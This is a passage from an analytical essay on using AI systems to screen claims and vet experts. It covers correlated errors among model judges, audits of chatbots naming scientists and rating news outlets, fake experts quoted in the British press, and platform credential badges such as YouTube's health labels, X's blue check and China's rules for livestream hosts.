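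Proving that competing intermediaries are reliable runs into the same circularity, because someone must know which of the surviving beliefs are true to show that the intermediaries' arguments tend to leave the public with true beliefs. Williams presumes that specialisation makes human intermediaries generally good, but offers no measurements of how often they get things right. Competition does provide a group of people with a motive to find mistakes and the freedom to publish them. This supports competition as a way to correct errors, and the same argument holds for AI screeners if rivals can see and challenge their verdicts.

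### When screeners make the same mistakes

Competition catches errors only if the competitors make different ones. Suppose five screeners each judge 90% of claims correctly, independently of one another. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

$$10(0.9)^3(0.1)^2 + 5(0.9)^4(0.1) + (0.9)^5 \approx 0.991$$

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that if voters are independent and each is right more often than wrong, a large enough majority is almost certainly right. With five independent screeners that are each right 90% of the time, the majority would be wrong on about 8,600 of a million claims. But if five companies sell the same model under different names and their screeners all return the same verdicts, the majority is no more accurate than a single screener and would be wrong on 100,000.

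Real screeners will fall somewhere in between. In a simple model of this, all five give the same verdict on a share *c* of the claims, still with 90% accuracy, and judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two screeners' errors is then also *c*, and the majority is wrong on a share of claims equal to

$$0.1c + 0.0086(1-c)$$

| Correlation of errors (*c*) | Majority verdicts that are wrong | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
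|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.002% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Correlated errors weaken unanimous verdicts most. When five independent screeners all agree, they are wrong about once in 59,000 times, but with a correlation of just 0.2 they are wrong about once in 34. Adding more screeners doesn't remove the 0.1*c* in the formula, so some error remains however many systems vote, as long as their errors correlate at all. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a more general model.

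In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems to become more alike. They warn that if most people rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives, society may settle on a few ways of gathering information, framing problems and weighing evidence. They also describe a loop in which one system reports a false rumour that a company is about to collapse and others repeat it, so it appears to have many sources.

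Several groups have measured how often models already make the same errors. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Some of this overlap is natural, since certain wrong answers seem plausible to everybody. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

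Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The three come from competing companies and averaged 92% accuracy. Independent judges that good would reach about 98% by majority vote, and these reached 93.3%. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts that into an effective number of independent judges,

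$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{3}{1+2(0.56)} \approx 1.4$$

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation. The result describes how much statistical information the votes carry and doesn't predict the majority's accuracy.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the same formula and found that nine models from seven families were worth 2.2 independent votes. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. However, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and the annotators were badly split on some items, so a model marked wrong on those may only have agreed with the minority.

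None of these tasks is quite fact-checking. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, which uses 300 real claims from fact-checking organisations, each with a fixed packet of evidence. A small open model judged 186 claims correctly. Asking it five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised that to 196. They also tested a system in which some models propose findings and another audits them. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the system's verdicts more accurate or more independent of the single judge. The models were small, so the results are only weak evidence about the best current systems.

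A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but counting votes couldn't show which one.

Forecasts are the most worrying case because they are supposed to provide an outside check. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that on 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in typical groups of people. Some correlation is unavoidable, since sensible forecasters all look wrong together when something unlikely happens. Still, agreement among several models adds little to one model's forecast, so forecasts have to be checked against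 what actually happens.

Other evidence, however, favors combining checkers. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) found that most errors in checking legal claims were specific to one model, and concluded that voting among models could help considerably. For scientific claims, *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) paired language models with a different kind of checker, trained only to tell whether one text supports or contradicts another. When the two agreed, they were right on 78% to 91% of claims, depending on the language model, which was always a higher rate than either achieved overall. But treating every disagreement as "not enough evidence" was a mistake. With one of the language models, this rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overrode 133 correct ones.

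Coming from different companies is therefore poor evidence that AI products are independent, and using different methods is somewhat better evidence. More diversity can also mean less accuracy if the added judges are weak. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of all 11 was still less accurate than a vote of the best three. The same presumably applies to Williams's intermediaries, since ten careless newspapers would not help the public much even if they were independent of one another.

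### Four risks

The case against central screening combines several dangers that need different remedies. One is that an honest mistake can spread widely. A newspaper that misreads a study misleads its own readers, while a central screener that misreads it applies the error to every post on the subject. Central control also makes mistakes easier to fix, because one correction can fix every affected verdict at once. The risk is therefore greatest where nobody notices the mistake or can report it.

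Capture is different because the error is deliberate. An owner or a government changes the verdicts that matter to it and leaves the rest alone. Altering 500 verdicts out of a million would lower measured accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss it. Examples include owner-driven changes to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the Indian government's plan for a unit to fact-check claims about its own business. Competition helps against capture if the rivals have different owners, even if their models make many of the same honest mistakes.

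Even a highly accurate screener can silence a minority that is right, without anyone intending it. Suppose experts and dissenters disagree on 100 questions and the experts are right on 95. A screener that deletes every dissenting post is right 95% of the time, but it also deletes all five corrections. If the deletions stop other people from following up those ideas, the errors will not be discovered later. Vetting people carries the same danger. A screener that scores experts against its own answers will mark down those who are right where it is wrong, just as the AI graders in the study by Kim and colleagues underrated better models.

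The last risk is that people lose the skill of judging for themselves. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a search engine returns documents and leaves the reader to weigh them, while a chatbot returns one fluent answer. They think readers come to feel they know something without having judged it. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept that people have always handed mental work to tools such as writing, often without harm. They blame the harm on delegation without boundaries, and suggest requiring AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

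Both papers argue that this risk exists but don't measure it. Marchal and colleagues share the worry but note that the effects could take years to appear. They also describe the opposite possibility, in which an AI system checks a broker's advice for conflicts of interest and suggests questions for the client to ask. A novice who never had the skill to check such advice loses nothing by getting this help. But if fewer people practise checking claims, fewer will be able to notice when the screener fails, which would make the other three risks harder to control.

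### The case for central screening

Leaving false claims unscreened also harms people. Human fact-checkers are too few and too slow to deal with most false claims. Platforms already decide centrally which posts people see, usually by predicting what will hold their attention. Even a mediocre AI screener could improve on that.

Williams discusses Ben Saunders's argument, based on Mill's own principles, for temporarily censoring vaccine misinformation during a pandemic. In Saunders's view, debate needs time and reasonably calm participants, and people have neither in an emergency, so false claims do more damage and replies work less well. Thagard goes further and wants the worst intermediaries removed altogether, because he doubts that people who already believe misinformation can easily be persuaded to give it up.

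Some arithmetic helps to show what an emergency changes. Let *k* be the harm of removing a true claim divided by the harm of leaving a false one up. If *p* is the probability that a claim is false, removing it does more good than harm when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a missed falsehood, the screener should remove a claim only when it is at least 90% likely to be false. If an epidemic triples the damage from false claims, the ratio falls to 3 and 75% is enough. But an epidemic also makes it more harmful to suppress a true claim, such as an early warning about a drug's side effects. If that harm triples as well, the threshold returns to 90%. Removals by the screener whose flags were right 27% of the time would be justified only if a missed falsehood did about 2.7 times as much harm as a wrongful removal.

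Williams replies to Saunders that even well-meaning governments struggle to recognise when an exception applies, and that they often spread confused or false messages themselves. Following the philosopher Maxime Lepoutre, he adds that a ban can draw attention to what it forbids, and that a public trial gives the offender publicity. Saunders grants that falsehoods may spread faster than censors can act, and that censorship may damage trust in government. These are good reasons to keep emergency powers narrow, but they don't show that nothing should ever be removed. Williams doesn't claim that general rules must hold in every situation.

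His argument is also much weaker against labeling posts than against deleting them. He recommends answering false claims with better speech, and a label that includes reasons and leaves the post up is an example of such speech. Rivals can quote it and point out its errors, as they can with a newspaper article.

Marchal and colleagues think protecting a shared body of evidence might require some central moderation, although they call this fraught because standards of evidence differ between cultures. At a minimum, they want the systems to be transparent, to be open to revision, and to have no single owner. An emergency rule could meet part of that standard if it expired on a fixed date and the platform kept every removed post, and the reason for removing it, where outsiders could later count the mistakes.

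## Language models asked to name experts and rate sources

A student who wants a supervisor or a journalist who wants a comment can already ask a chatbot who the leading people in a field are. The answer is a form of vetting, since it names a few people and leaves out everyone else. Researchers have mostly audited such answers about scientists, because publication records show whether a scientist exists and what they have worked on. The records don't show how often a scientist is right, which Forethought's tracker would be designed to measure.

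### Checking names against publication records

In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six models to name physicists: four versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. Some requests were for the five or 100 most influential physicists, some were for physicists from a particular subfield, decade or career stage, and some were for a "statistical twin", someone whose academic profile resembled a given person's. They repeated every request three times a day for a month, then looked up the names in the American Physical Society's records, which go back to 1893, and in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research.

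Most of the names belonged to real physicists. For most models, more than 80% of the names matched the society's records when the request was for top experts, a subfield or a decade. Fewer matched when it was for a career stage or a twin. Some of the unmatched names seem to have been invented, but others may belong to physicists who publish elsewhere and so aren't in the records.

The models were worse at describing the people they named. Fewer than 75% of the recommended scientists had been active in the requested decade, and even the best model at identifying career stages was right only slightly more than half the time. Accuracy fell further when the models also had to cite a paper by each person. Gemma 2 gave the same paper identifier for every physics education researcher, and no such paper existed.

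Some of the twin requests were traps. When Barolo and colleagues asked for a physicist resembling Kamala Harris, the former US vice-president, some models named women of colour in influential positions and others named physicists with no meaningful resemblance to her. Only Gemma 2 declined and asked what "twin" meant. Barolo told Computer Weekly (*Can LLMs understand scientists?*) that even for real scientists, some suggested twins were people with similar-looking names.

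All six models are now out of date, but a much larger audit found related problems in newer ones. In *Whose Name Comes Up?* (2026), the third study with that title, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues sent 928,800 requests to 43 models and checked the answers against records of nearly 6.7 million scholars in six disciplines. In each request, they told the model to act as a PhD student or a recruiter in one of five countries. The table shows how changing one part of the request affected the share of real people who fitted it.

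| Change to the request | What was checked | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five names instead of one | Field | −30 points |
| Ten names instead of one | Field | −42 points |
| Ten names instead of one | Career stage | −13 points |
| Ten names instead of one | Country | −22 points |
| Senior instead of junior professor | Career stage | +33 points |
| Ecuador instead of Germany | Country | −30 points |
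| Japan instead of Germany | Country | +18 points |

The language of the request and the role given to the model made little difference. List length matters most for a novice who wants several names to compare, because a longer list is more likely to include people from the wrong field. Larger models, proprietary models and those that reason before answering were generally more accurate, so some of these errors may be less common in current systems.

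### Who appears on the lists

Physicists based in the United States make up about 30% of the American Physical Society's authors, but they were more than half of the people recommended for every type of request in the first audit. Barolo and colleagues also used software to guess gender and ethnicity from names. All six models recommended a smaller share of people with Asian names, and a larger share with White names, than are found among the society's authors. The share of women was roughly in line with physics as a whole, but four of the six models named only men when asked for the top five experts.

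Fame also strongly affected whom the models named. The people they listed as top-five experts, senior scholars or "twins" of famous scientists often ranked above the 78th percentile for publications, citations and career length. About half of Gemma 2's recommendations included Nobel laureates.

Not all of this is a mistake, since a request for the most influential physicists ought to produce famous names. The standard of comparison also matters. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in the second *Whose Name Comes Up?*, measure how closely a list resembles the profession with

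$$\text{parity} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{f}|p_f - q_f|$$

where *p* is the share of the list that belongs to group *f*, and *q* is that group's share of all the physicists in the records. For prominence, the groups are the bottom 50% of authors by publications or citations, the next 30%, the next 15% and the top 5%. A list drawn entirely from the top 5% scores only 0.05. To score a perfect 1, a list of 100 experts would have to include 50 people from the bottom half of the profession, and hardly anyone looking for an expert would want that.

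Requests for junior researchers are better evidence of a problem, because the user has asked for people who are not yet established. In the third audit, the models were 33 points less accurate about career stage on those requests than on requests for senior professors. The overrepresentation of Americans is also hard to defend unless American physicists are more expert than physicists elsewhere, which the records can't establish.

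The evidence on gender and ethnicity is mixed. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked three models for lists of 50 scholars in various fields and found no significant skew by gender, race or country. In *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), models chose references for academic papers from a pool of candidates. GPT-4o favoured articles by men even when men were not the majority, while Claude Haiku and Sonnet over-selected whichever gender was more common in the pool. A correction that works for one model could therefore make another more biased.

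### Changing the prompt or searching the web

Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested whether users could fix these problems themselves. They questioned 22 models about physicists twice a day between December 2025 and January 2026, varying the settings and instructions.

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, produced different names from one request to the next, but the new names belonged to much the same kinds of people. Asking for a balanced list increased diversity, but fewer of the names matched real physicists. Accuracy fell most when the request was for women only and stayed high for men only. The training data probably contained less about female physicists, so the models could produce fewer real names.

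When the researchers added web search to two Gemini models, accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly, but the lists became less diverse by gender and ethnicity. None of the changes they tested improved both accuracy and parity. Search still looks like the safest choice for someone who needs one reliable name, because the expert has to be real.

### Why fame stands in for competence

A language model learns from text which names tend to appear near which topics. In this section, a person's prominence on a topic means how often text connects the person with that topic. People write more about good researchers than about bad ones, so prominence correlates with competence. But they also write more about researchers who have long careers, work at famous universities or appear on television.

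Models are also more accurate about prominent people. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) asked DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8×7B to list researchers' co-authors from memory. The lists were generally more accurate for highly cited researchers, though the gap was smaller in some fields, such as clinical medicine, and in parts of Africa. In one answer, a model recommended checking an academic database, then gave five names as an example of what a search might find.

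A made-up case shows how this can mislead a user. Ines has spent her career on a rare blood disorder, and the text a model learned from connects her with it 40 times. Max is a celebrity doctor who comments on every illness, and the text connects him with the disorder 400 times. Ines answers 95% of questions about it correctly and Max answers 60%. If the model recommends people in proportion to how often they are mentioned, it will name Max ten times out of eleven. Patients who follow its recommendation will get the right answer

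$$\frac{10}{11}\times 0.60 + \frac{1}{11}\times 0.95 \approx 0.63$$

or 63% of the time, when they could have had 95%. Asking the model repeatedly and taking its most common answer would make things slightly worse, because that answer is always Max.

Choosing an expert by prominence is still much better than choosing at random. Suppose competence and prominence both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. The most prominent of 100 experts will then, on average, be 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in competence, which is better than about 89% of the field. The most competent would be about 2.5 standard deviations above it. A novice who picks the most prominent expert therefore gets about half of the possible benefit, which may be enough for a sore back but not for a rare blood disorder.

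The tools people used before chatbots have biases too. Espín-Noboa told Computer Weekly that she became interested in the subject in 2021, when she was looking for keynote speakers and Google Scholar, which ranks people by citations, gave her page after page of men. Ranking by citations also favours older researchers and popular fields. But users can see that Google Scholar ranks by citations, whereas a chatbot gives a fluent reason for each name that may have little to do with why the name came up.

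Prestige may also influence a model that is given the work itself to assess. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) points out that text from the web is full of signals such as citation counts and the names of prestigious journals and universities. For *Prestige over merit* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o mini review the same manuscript thousands of times, changing only the author's name, institution and field. As the title indicates, prestige influenced the reviews. This is stronger evidence of bias than a skewed list of names, because the quality of the work did not vary.

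Searching the web doesn't remove the advantage of being easy to find. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four models with web search questions such as who is the best estate agent in Warsaw, 2,400 times in all. At least 25.8% of the answers named an individual, with rates from 9.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 38.0% for Grok 4.5. Answers that named someone cited that person's own website 2.6 percentage points more often than other answers did, and trade listings sites 4.3 points more often. Żatuchin works for Rankfor.AI, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, and he didn't test whether the recommended agents were any good. If having a website does lead to recommendations, anyone could improve their chances by buying one, but his result doesn't prove that it does.

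### Ratings of news outlets

Rating a news outlet is like vetting a person, because one judgement affects how readers treat everything the outlet publishes. In an early study, Yang and Menczer asked ChatGPT to rate the credibility of news outlets, including satirical and non-English ones. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) reports that these ratings correlated with those of human experts at 0.54.

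This figure is a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and would be 1 if the model and the experts ranked all the outlets in the same order. If the underlying ratings follow bell curves, 0.54 means that ChatGPT and the experts would agree on which of two randomly chosen outlets is more credible about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is enough agreement to help sort a long list for human review, but not to justify penalising an outlet.

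A high correlation wouldn't rule out political bias. Suppose a model copies the experts' ratings exactly, except that it rates every outlet on one political side half a standard deviation lower. If each side has half the outlets and both are equally credible on average, the ordinary correlation with the experts is still 0.97. As with the grader that favoured one politician, an auditor has to check each side separately.

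The experts' ratings may be biased. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, compared three models' ratings of outlets with those of two organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias Fact Check. Such ratings are politically contested, and commercial raters have faced government action over them. A model that agreed with them perfectly would reproduce any errors in them. Loru and colleagues also found that the models associated credibility with particular linguistic features. If a model relies on those features, an unreliable outlet could improve its rating by copying the style of a reliable one.

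Telling a model which political side to take can change its ratings. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), models played liberal, moderate or conservative participants and rated the accuracy of headlines. Human participants rated neutral headlines as most accurate, followed by headlines that suited their own side, then those that suited the other side. GPT 5.2 reproduced this pattern, and the gap between its ratings of own-side and other-side headlines was 0.86 times as large as the human gap. The researchers had told the model to take a side, so this isn't evidence of bias in its ordinary answers. But a chatbot that adapts to what it knows of a user's politics might also give higher ratings to sources that suit the user's side, and users with different politics would then get different ratings for the same source.

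*LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) examined whether GPT could label an outlet's political bias from its web domain alone. A model given only the domain has to rely on what its training data included about the outlet, which may be nothing for a small local site. It should decline to rate such outlets, but a correlation covers only the outlets a model has rated, so a model that skips the difficult cases can look more accurate than one that guesses. Auditors should therefore publish the share of outlets left unrated beside the correlation. Readers also need the most help with outlets they have never heard of, which are often the ones least covered in the training data.

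*Profiling News Media* draws on the method that professional fact-checkers use to assess outlets, instead of asking the model for a credibility rating. This seems more promising, because an outlet could dispute a specific finding about its sourcing more easily than an overall score.

### Experts who did not exist

Human editors can also mistake visibility for expertise. In April 2025 the trade publication Press Gazette reported that British and American media had widely quoted fake and dubious experts. One was Barbara Santini, whom publications had presented as a psychiatrist and who supposedly worked for a website selling sex toys. She appeared in the British media dozens of times but, according to Press Gazette's *Named 50 experts and linked brands publishers should treat with caution*, does not exist. Three related home-improvement companies had supplied more than 20 other fake experts,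 on subjects from interior design to gardening.

Many of the fake experts got into the news through journalist-request services, where reporters post the kind of comment they need and would-be experts reply. The replies suited lifestyle articles, which need a quick and uncontroversial quotation. Mediaweek's *Inside the media's fake expert problem* reports that safe, generic commentary got past routine checks. The companies behind the profiles wanted quotations in national newspapers because these help them appear more prominently in search results. Communicate's *Fake experts expose trust risks for journalists and PRs* (2026) reports that more than 50 unverifiable experts had appeared over 1,000 times across UK news outlets.

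AI was probably part of the fraud. Waugh (2025), in *Publishers delete and amend stories based on dubious experts*, writes that the people responsible may have used it to generate both the profiles and the comments. AI has certainly made this easier, though people can invent experts without it. In a related case, the fabrication seems to have originated with the publisher. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that within two months a site called News-USA Today had quoted five EFF experts who did not exist, and linked this to the use of AI to write news.

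*The rise of untraceable experts in UK press* describes how NeoMam Studios, the marketing agency that worked with Press Gazette, checked experts. Researchers looked for each expert on the company's own pages, then on trade and review sites, then on social media. They counted a person as untraceable if they found nothing, or nothing that suggested the claimed expertise. The agency did this by hand because it didn't trust automation to exhaust the possibilities. An AI system could run the same searches in seconds, but it could make the same two kinds of error: accepting a careful fraudster who has created a company page and a social media profile, or flagging a competent plumber who has neither.

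Publishers responded by deleting or amending dozens of stories. Ponsford (2025), in *PR industry alarmed at rise of fake commenters exposed by Press Gazette*, reports that the BBC removed an article, one national publisher phoned all its freelance contributors to warn them, and several were reviewing how they used the request services. The problem continued. Waugh and Ponsford (2026), in *Faces of fakery*, examined 250 articles quoting experts, published in five British tabloids in late 2024 and 2025. In 24 cases the expert didn't exist, couldn't be traced or wasn't named. Waugh and Ponsford chose those newspapers because all five had published doubtful experts before, so the rate of nearly 10% doesn't apply to the press as a whole.

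Fake experts are a particular danger for a screener that relies on prominence. If a model were trained on those newspapers, its training data would include Santini's name dozens of times, next to a medical title and in publications there was good reason to trust. A real psychiatrist who never talks to reporters might not appear at all. Counting the newspapers as independent sources would make the error worse, as with Goldman's disciples, because they had all relied on the same company's word.

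A reporter could have checked Santini's title quickly, since psychiatrists who practise in Britain must be on a public medical register. There is no such register for cleaners, so only Buckingham Palace could say that it had no record of Anne Simmons, a supposed former royal cleaner whose stories The Times and other publications later withdrew.

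## Platform badges and licences for experts

A reporter can look up a psychiatrist on a public register in a few minutes, but thousands of viewers won't each do the same. A platform could check once and show everyone the result, as Amico-Korby and colleagues proposed in 2023. YouTube does something similar for health videos, and China requires livestreaming platforms to check some hosts' qualifications. The social network X sells a badge that many people still take as a sign of verification.

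A badge may show who runs an account, whether that person holds a licence, or how often they are right. None of these four schemes measures accuracy, although viewers may take a badge as a sign of it.

### Displaying credentials that already exist

Amico-Korby and colleagues proposed that social media verification should show expertise as well as identity. At the time, Twitter and Facebook were experimenting with paid verification, and most of the discussion was about impersonation. Airline passengers rely on an aviation authority to vet their pilot, and patients rely on medical licences in the same way. Social media users have no such system and must judge for themselves whether someone called "Dr. Bill" is an expert.

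The proposal anticipates the objections that social networks shouldn't decide whom the public trusts, have little reason to do the job well, and would end up in political disputes. It responds that existing institutions would award the credentials, and the platform would only collect and display them, without judging expertise itself. This should be fairly simple for a company used to handling large amounts of data.

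The platform would still have to choose the institutions. Amico-Korby and colleagues would start with those that democratic governments authorise, because such governments have reasons to protect people from bad advice and have already worked out which occupations need a licence. Goldman counted credentials among a novice's evidence, and Levy's reply applies here too, since a badge that repeats the medical authorities' judgement won't reassure people who distrust those authorities. A global platform would also have to decide which governments are democratic, and a good doctor licensed anywhere else would not get a badge.

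The mildest version marks the accounts of experts who post about their own field, and users could still follow people without the mark. A stricter platform could rank experts higher in search, give them different rules for comments, or restrict the sharing of other people's posts. The strictest version, which the proposal calls the school model, admits only verified experts.

Software could do much of the checking by matching an account to a licensing register and removing the badge when the licence lapses. But the register only shows that a Dr William Jones is licensed, not that he runs the account, so the platform also needs to check his identity. It also has to decide whether each post falls within his field. A language model could probably do this for most posts, but a cardiologist discussing whether a vaccine inflames the heart would be hard to classify.

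### YouTube's labels for health sources

Amico-Korby and colleagues cite YouTube's treatment of medical videos as a proof of concept. YouTube's principles came largely from the National Academy of Medicine's *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*, which resulted from a project that began in March 2021. YouTube's health division sponsored the project, and an independent group of experts advised it.

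YouTube says doctors, nurses, psychologists, family therapists and clinical social workers in ten countries can apply for the label. They need a licence and must promise to follow principles for sharing health information. Their channels must focus mainly on health and have no active strikes for breaking YouTube's rules. An organisation can apply if a licensed professional oversees its videos. Accredited hospitals and public health departments in the countries covered qualify without applying. Drug companies, health insurers and makers of medical devices can't apply.

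An outside company, LegitScript, coordinates the licence checks and may consult licensing bodies. YouTube's software can presumably count strikes and viewing hours, but YouTube doesn't say whether people or software review the rest. A decision typically takes one to two months. YouTube reassesses accepted channels periodically, so a doctor who loses a licence might keep the label until the next check.

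YouTube also requires applicants to have more than 1,500 hours of public viewing in the past year, or 1.5 million views of their short videos in 90 days. At five minutes a view, 1,500 hours is 18,000 views. This requirement measures popularity rather than competence. A popular doctor could meet it without much difficulty, but a specialist in a rare blood disorder might never do so.

When YouTube opened applications, it announced that accepted channels would get a panel identifying their owner as a licensed healthcare professional, and that their videos could appear in special health sections of the search results. The requirements don't limit the panel to videos within the owner's specialty, so it could also appear on an eye surgeon's videos about diet.

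*Who is perceived to be an expert on COVID-19 vaccines* (Jalbert, Harris and Williams, 2025) reports four experiments in which people saw Twitter profiles with or without biomedical credentials. People were more likely to see the account's owner as an expert on Covid vaccination when the profile included credentials, even if they were hesitant about vaccines themselves. Checking that credentials are genuine therefore seems worthwhile.

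However, people can see someone as an expert without believing a particular post. In an experiment with posts about Covid and measles vaccines, verification badges made no difference to how accurate people thought the posts were. Neither result comes from a test of YouTube's own labels. Higher placement in search results may matter more than the labels, because it affects what people watch even if they never read the labels.

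### X's blue check and the European Commission

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, a blue check meant that the company had verified that the account belonged to a journalist, politician or other public figure. Since April 2023, it has gone to paying subscribers whether or not they are well known (Insurance Journal, 2025). X now says the check means that the account has an active Premium subscription, not that anyone has verified the holder's identity. Subscribers also need a photo, a confirmed phone number, recent activity and no signs of deception or spam. Software could test most of these conditions, though X says its team reviews each account before the check appears.

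On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in the first decision to find a platform in breach of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on the duties of online platforms. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that X broke the Act's ban on deceptive design by letting anyone pay for "verified" status without meaningfully verifying who they were. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, adds that the Commission thought this exposed users to scams and impersonation.

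The Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't require platforms to verify anyone, as the Polish regulator UKE noted in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025). X could sell a badge, but it couldn't suggest that the badge confirmed something X hadn't checked.

BEUC, a European consumer group, describes the problem the old check mark solved. A fan finds ten accounts with the same singer's name, and if only the real singer can get a check mark, the fan knows which one to follow. If the singer and three of the nine impostors can each buy one, only one of the four check marks belongs to the singer. If the singer refuses to pay and the three impostors still do, all of the check marks are on fake accounts.

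The Commission also found that X's public archive of advertisements was inadequate and that X had failed to give researchers access to public data. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* attributes €45 million of the fine to the blue check, €40 million to researchers' access and €35 million to the archive. None of the three breaches concerned which opinions X allowed people to post, though President Trump called the fine censorship.

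A committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision in January 2026. The Commission published its 181-page version in May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

X appealed to the EU's General Court in February. The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU's record €120 million fine* lists Musk and several companies linked to X as plaintiffs. One of those companies asks the court to annul the whole decision or, failing that, all or part of its fines, according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). X also objects to the Commission's handling of evidence, arguing that the conditions for seeing documents made it difficult to prepare a defence (Brandstätter and Hirst, 2026, *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act court appeal*).

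X began showing users an explanation of the check in 2025, before the fine. In the European Economic Area, it now calls holders "Premium" instead of "verified". ID.nl's *X communiceert in Europa nu duidelijk dat je blauwe vinkjes kunt kopen* describes a notice at the top of the site telling European users that people buy the check.

Reports differ on whether the Commission has approved these changes. Telecinco's *Bruselas da por buenos los cambios de Musk en la marca azul* (2026) says the Commission accepted X's remedies for the blue check in July 2026. But the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) covers only advertising and researchers' access. BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) confirms that the appeal continues despite the agreement.

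BEUC thinks the new wording isn't enough. The badge looks the same as it did when it meant verification, and people still call its holders verified users. BEUC also says that X's algorithm seems to promote their posts, including investment scams, for a subscription starting at $3 a month. X says its cheapest tier doesn't include the badge, so the badge costs more than that. X openly sells higher placement for replies as part of the subscription. A scammer who pays can therefore get both a familiar symbol and a larger audience, and the new wording doesn't reduce that audience.

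### China's rule for online hosts

China requires online hosts to hold a relevant professional qualification before they present content on subjects that demand a high level of expertise, such as medicine, finance, law or education. The rule is Article 13 of the Code of Conduct for Online Presenters, which the National Radio and Television Administration and the Ministry of Culture and Tourism issued on 8 June 2022. Hosts must give their certificate to the streaming platform, which must review it and keep a record, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Code of Conduct for Internet Anchors*.

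This resembles the school model, but applies only to certain subjects and people. The code covers only livestreamers and others who perform or present programmes online. Fortune (2022) reported that platforms also had to approve these hosts' content before broadcast.

The government left platforms to decide which qualifications were necessary. South China Morning Post's *China bans over 30 live-streaming behaviours* noted in 2022 that the authorities hadn't specified them. TMTPost's *China Introduces New Code of Conduct for Liverstreamers to Curb Barbaric Growth* reported that many platforms said they already had requirements.

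Annie Lab's *No new Chinese law on influencers; livestream regulations took effect in 2022* (2025) examined the published requirements of two large platforms. On WeChat, an account that registers as a doctor or nurse must show employment at a hospital in the country's highest tier, and a "medical researcher" must have national awards. Bilibili accepts certificates together with written consent from the relevant institution. Neither platform requires a university degree. A hospital's tier is easy to check, but WeChat's rule shuts out competent doctors at village clinics. Annie Lab doesn't say whether software or staff examine the documents.

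Hosts who break Article 13 repeatedly or seriously can lose the right to broadcast and be put on a blacklist or warning list. The code sets no fines and mentions criminal liability only in general terms.

In late October 2025, news outlets and social media posts around the world announced a new Chinese law that required influencers to prove their qualifications, with fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Annie Lab, a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, searched the records of China's legislature and internet regulator and found no such law. None of the news reports had identified the regulation, so their number added little evidence that the story was true. The fines came from an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which has no evident connection to the code.

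Some enforcement became stricter that year. On 1 August the internet regulator and two other agencies issued a notice about medical content on social media, with clearer instructions on how platforms should verify credentials. In October state television reported that Beijing's internet regulator had told platforms to block accounts impersonating doctors, lawyers and financial experts, and had published their names. As of Annie Lab's analysis in November 2025, the government had not amended the 2022 code.

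### Who bears the cost of a wrongful refusal

Wrongly refusing an expert a badge is a false positive, and the harm to the expert depends on how the platform treats people without one.

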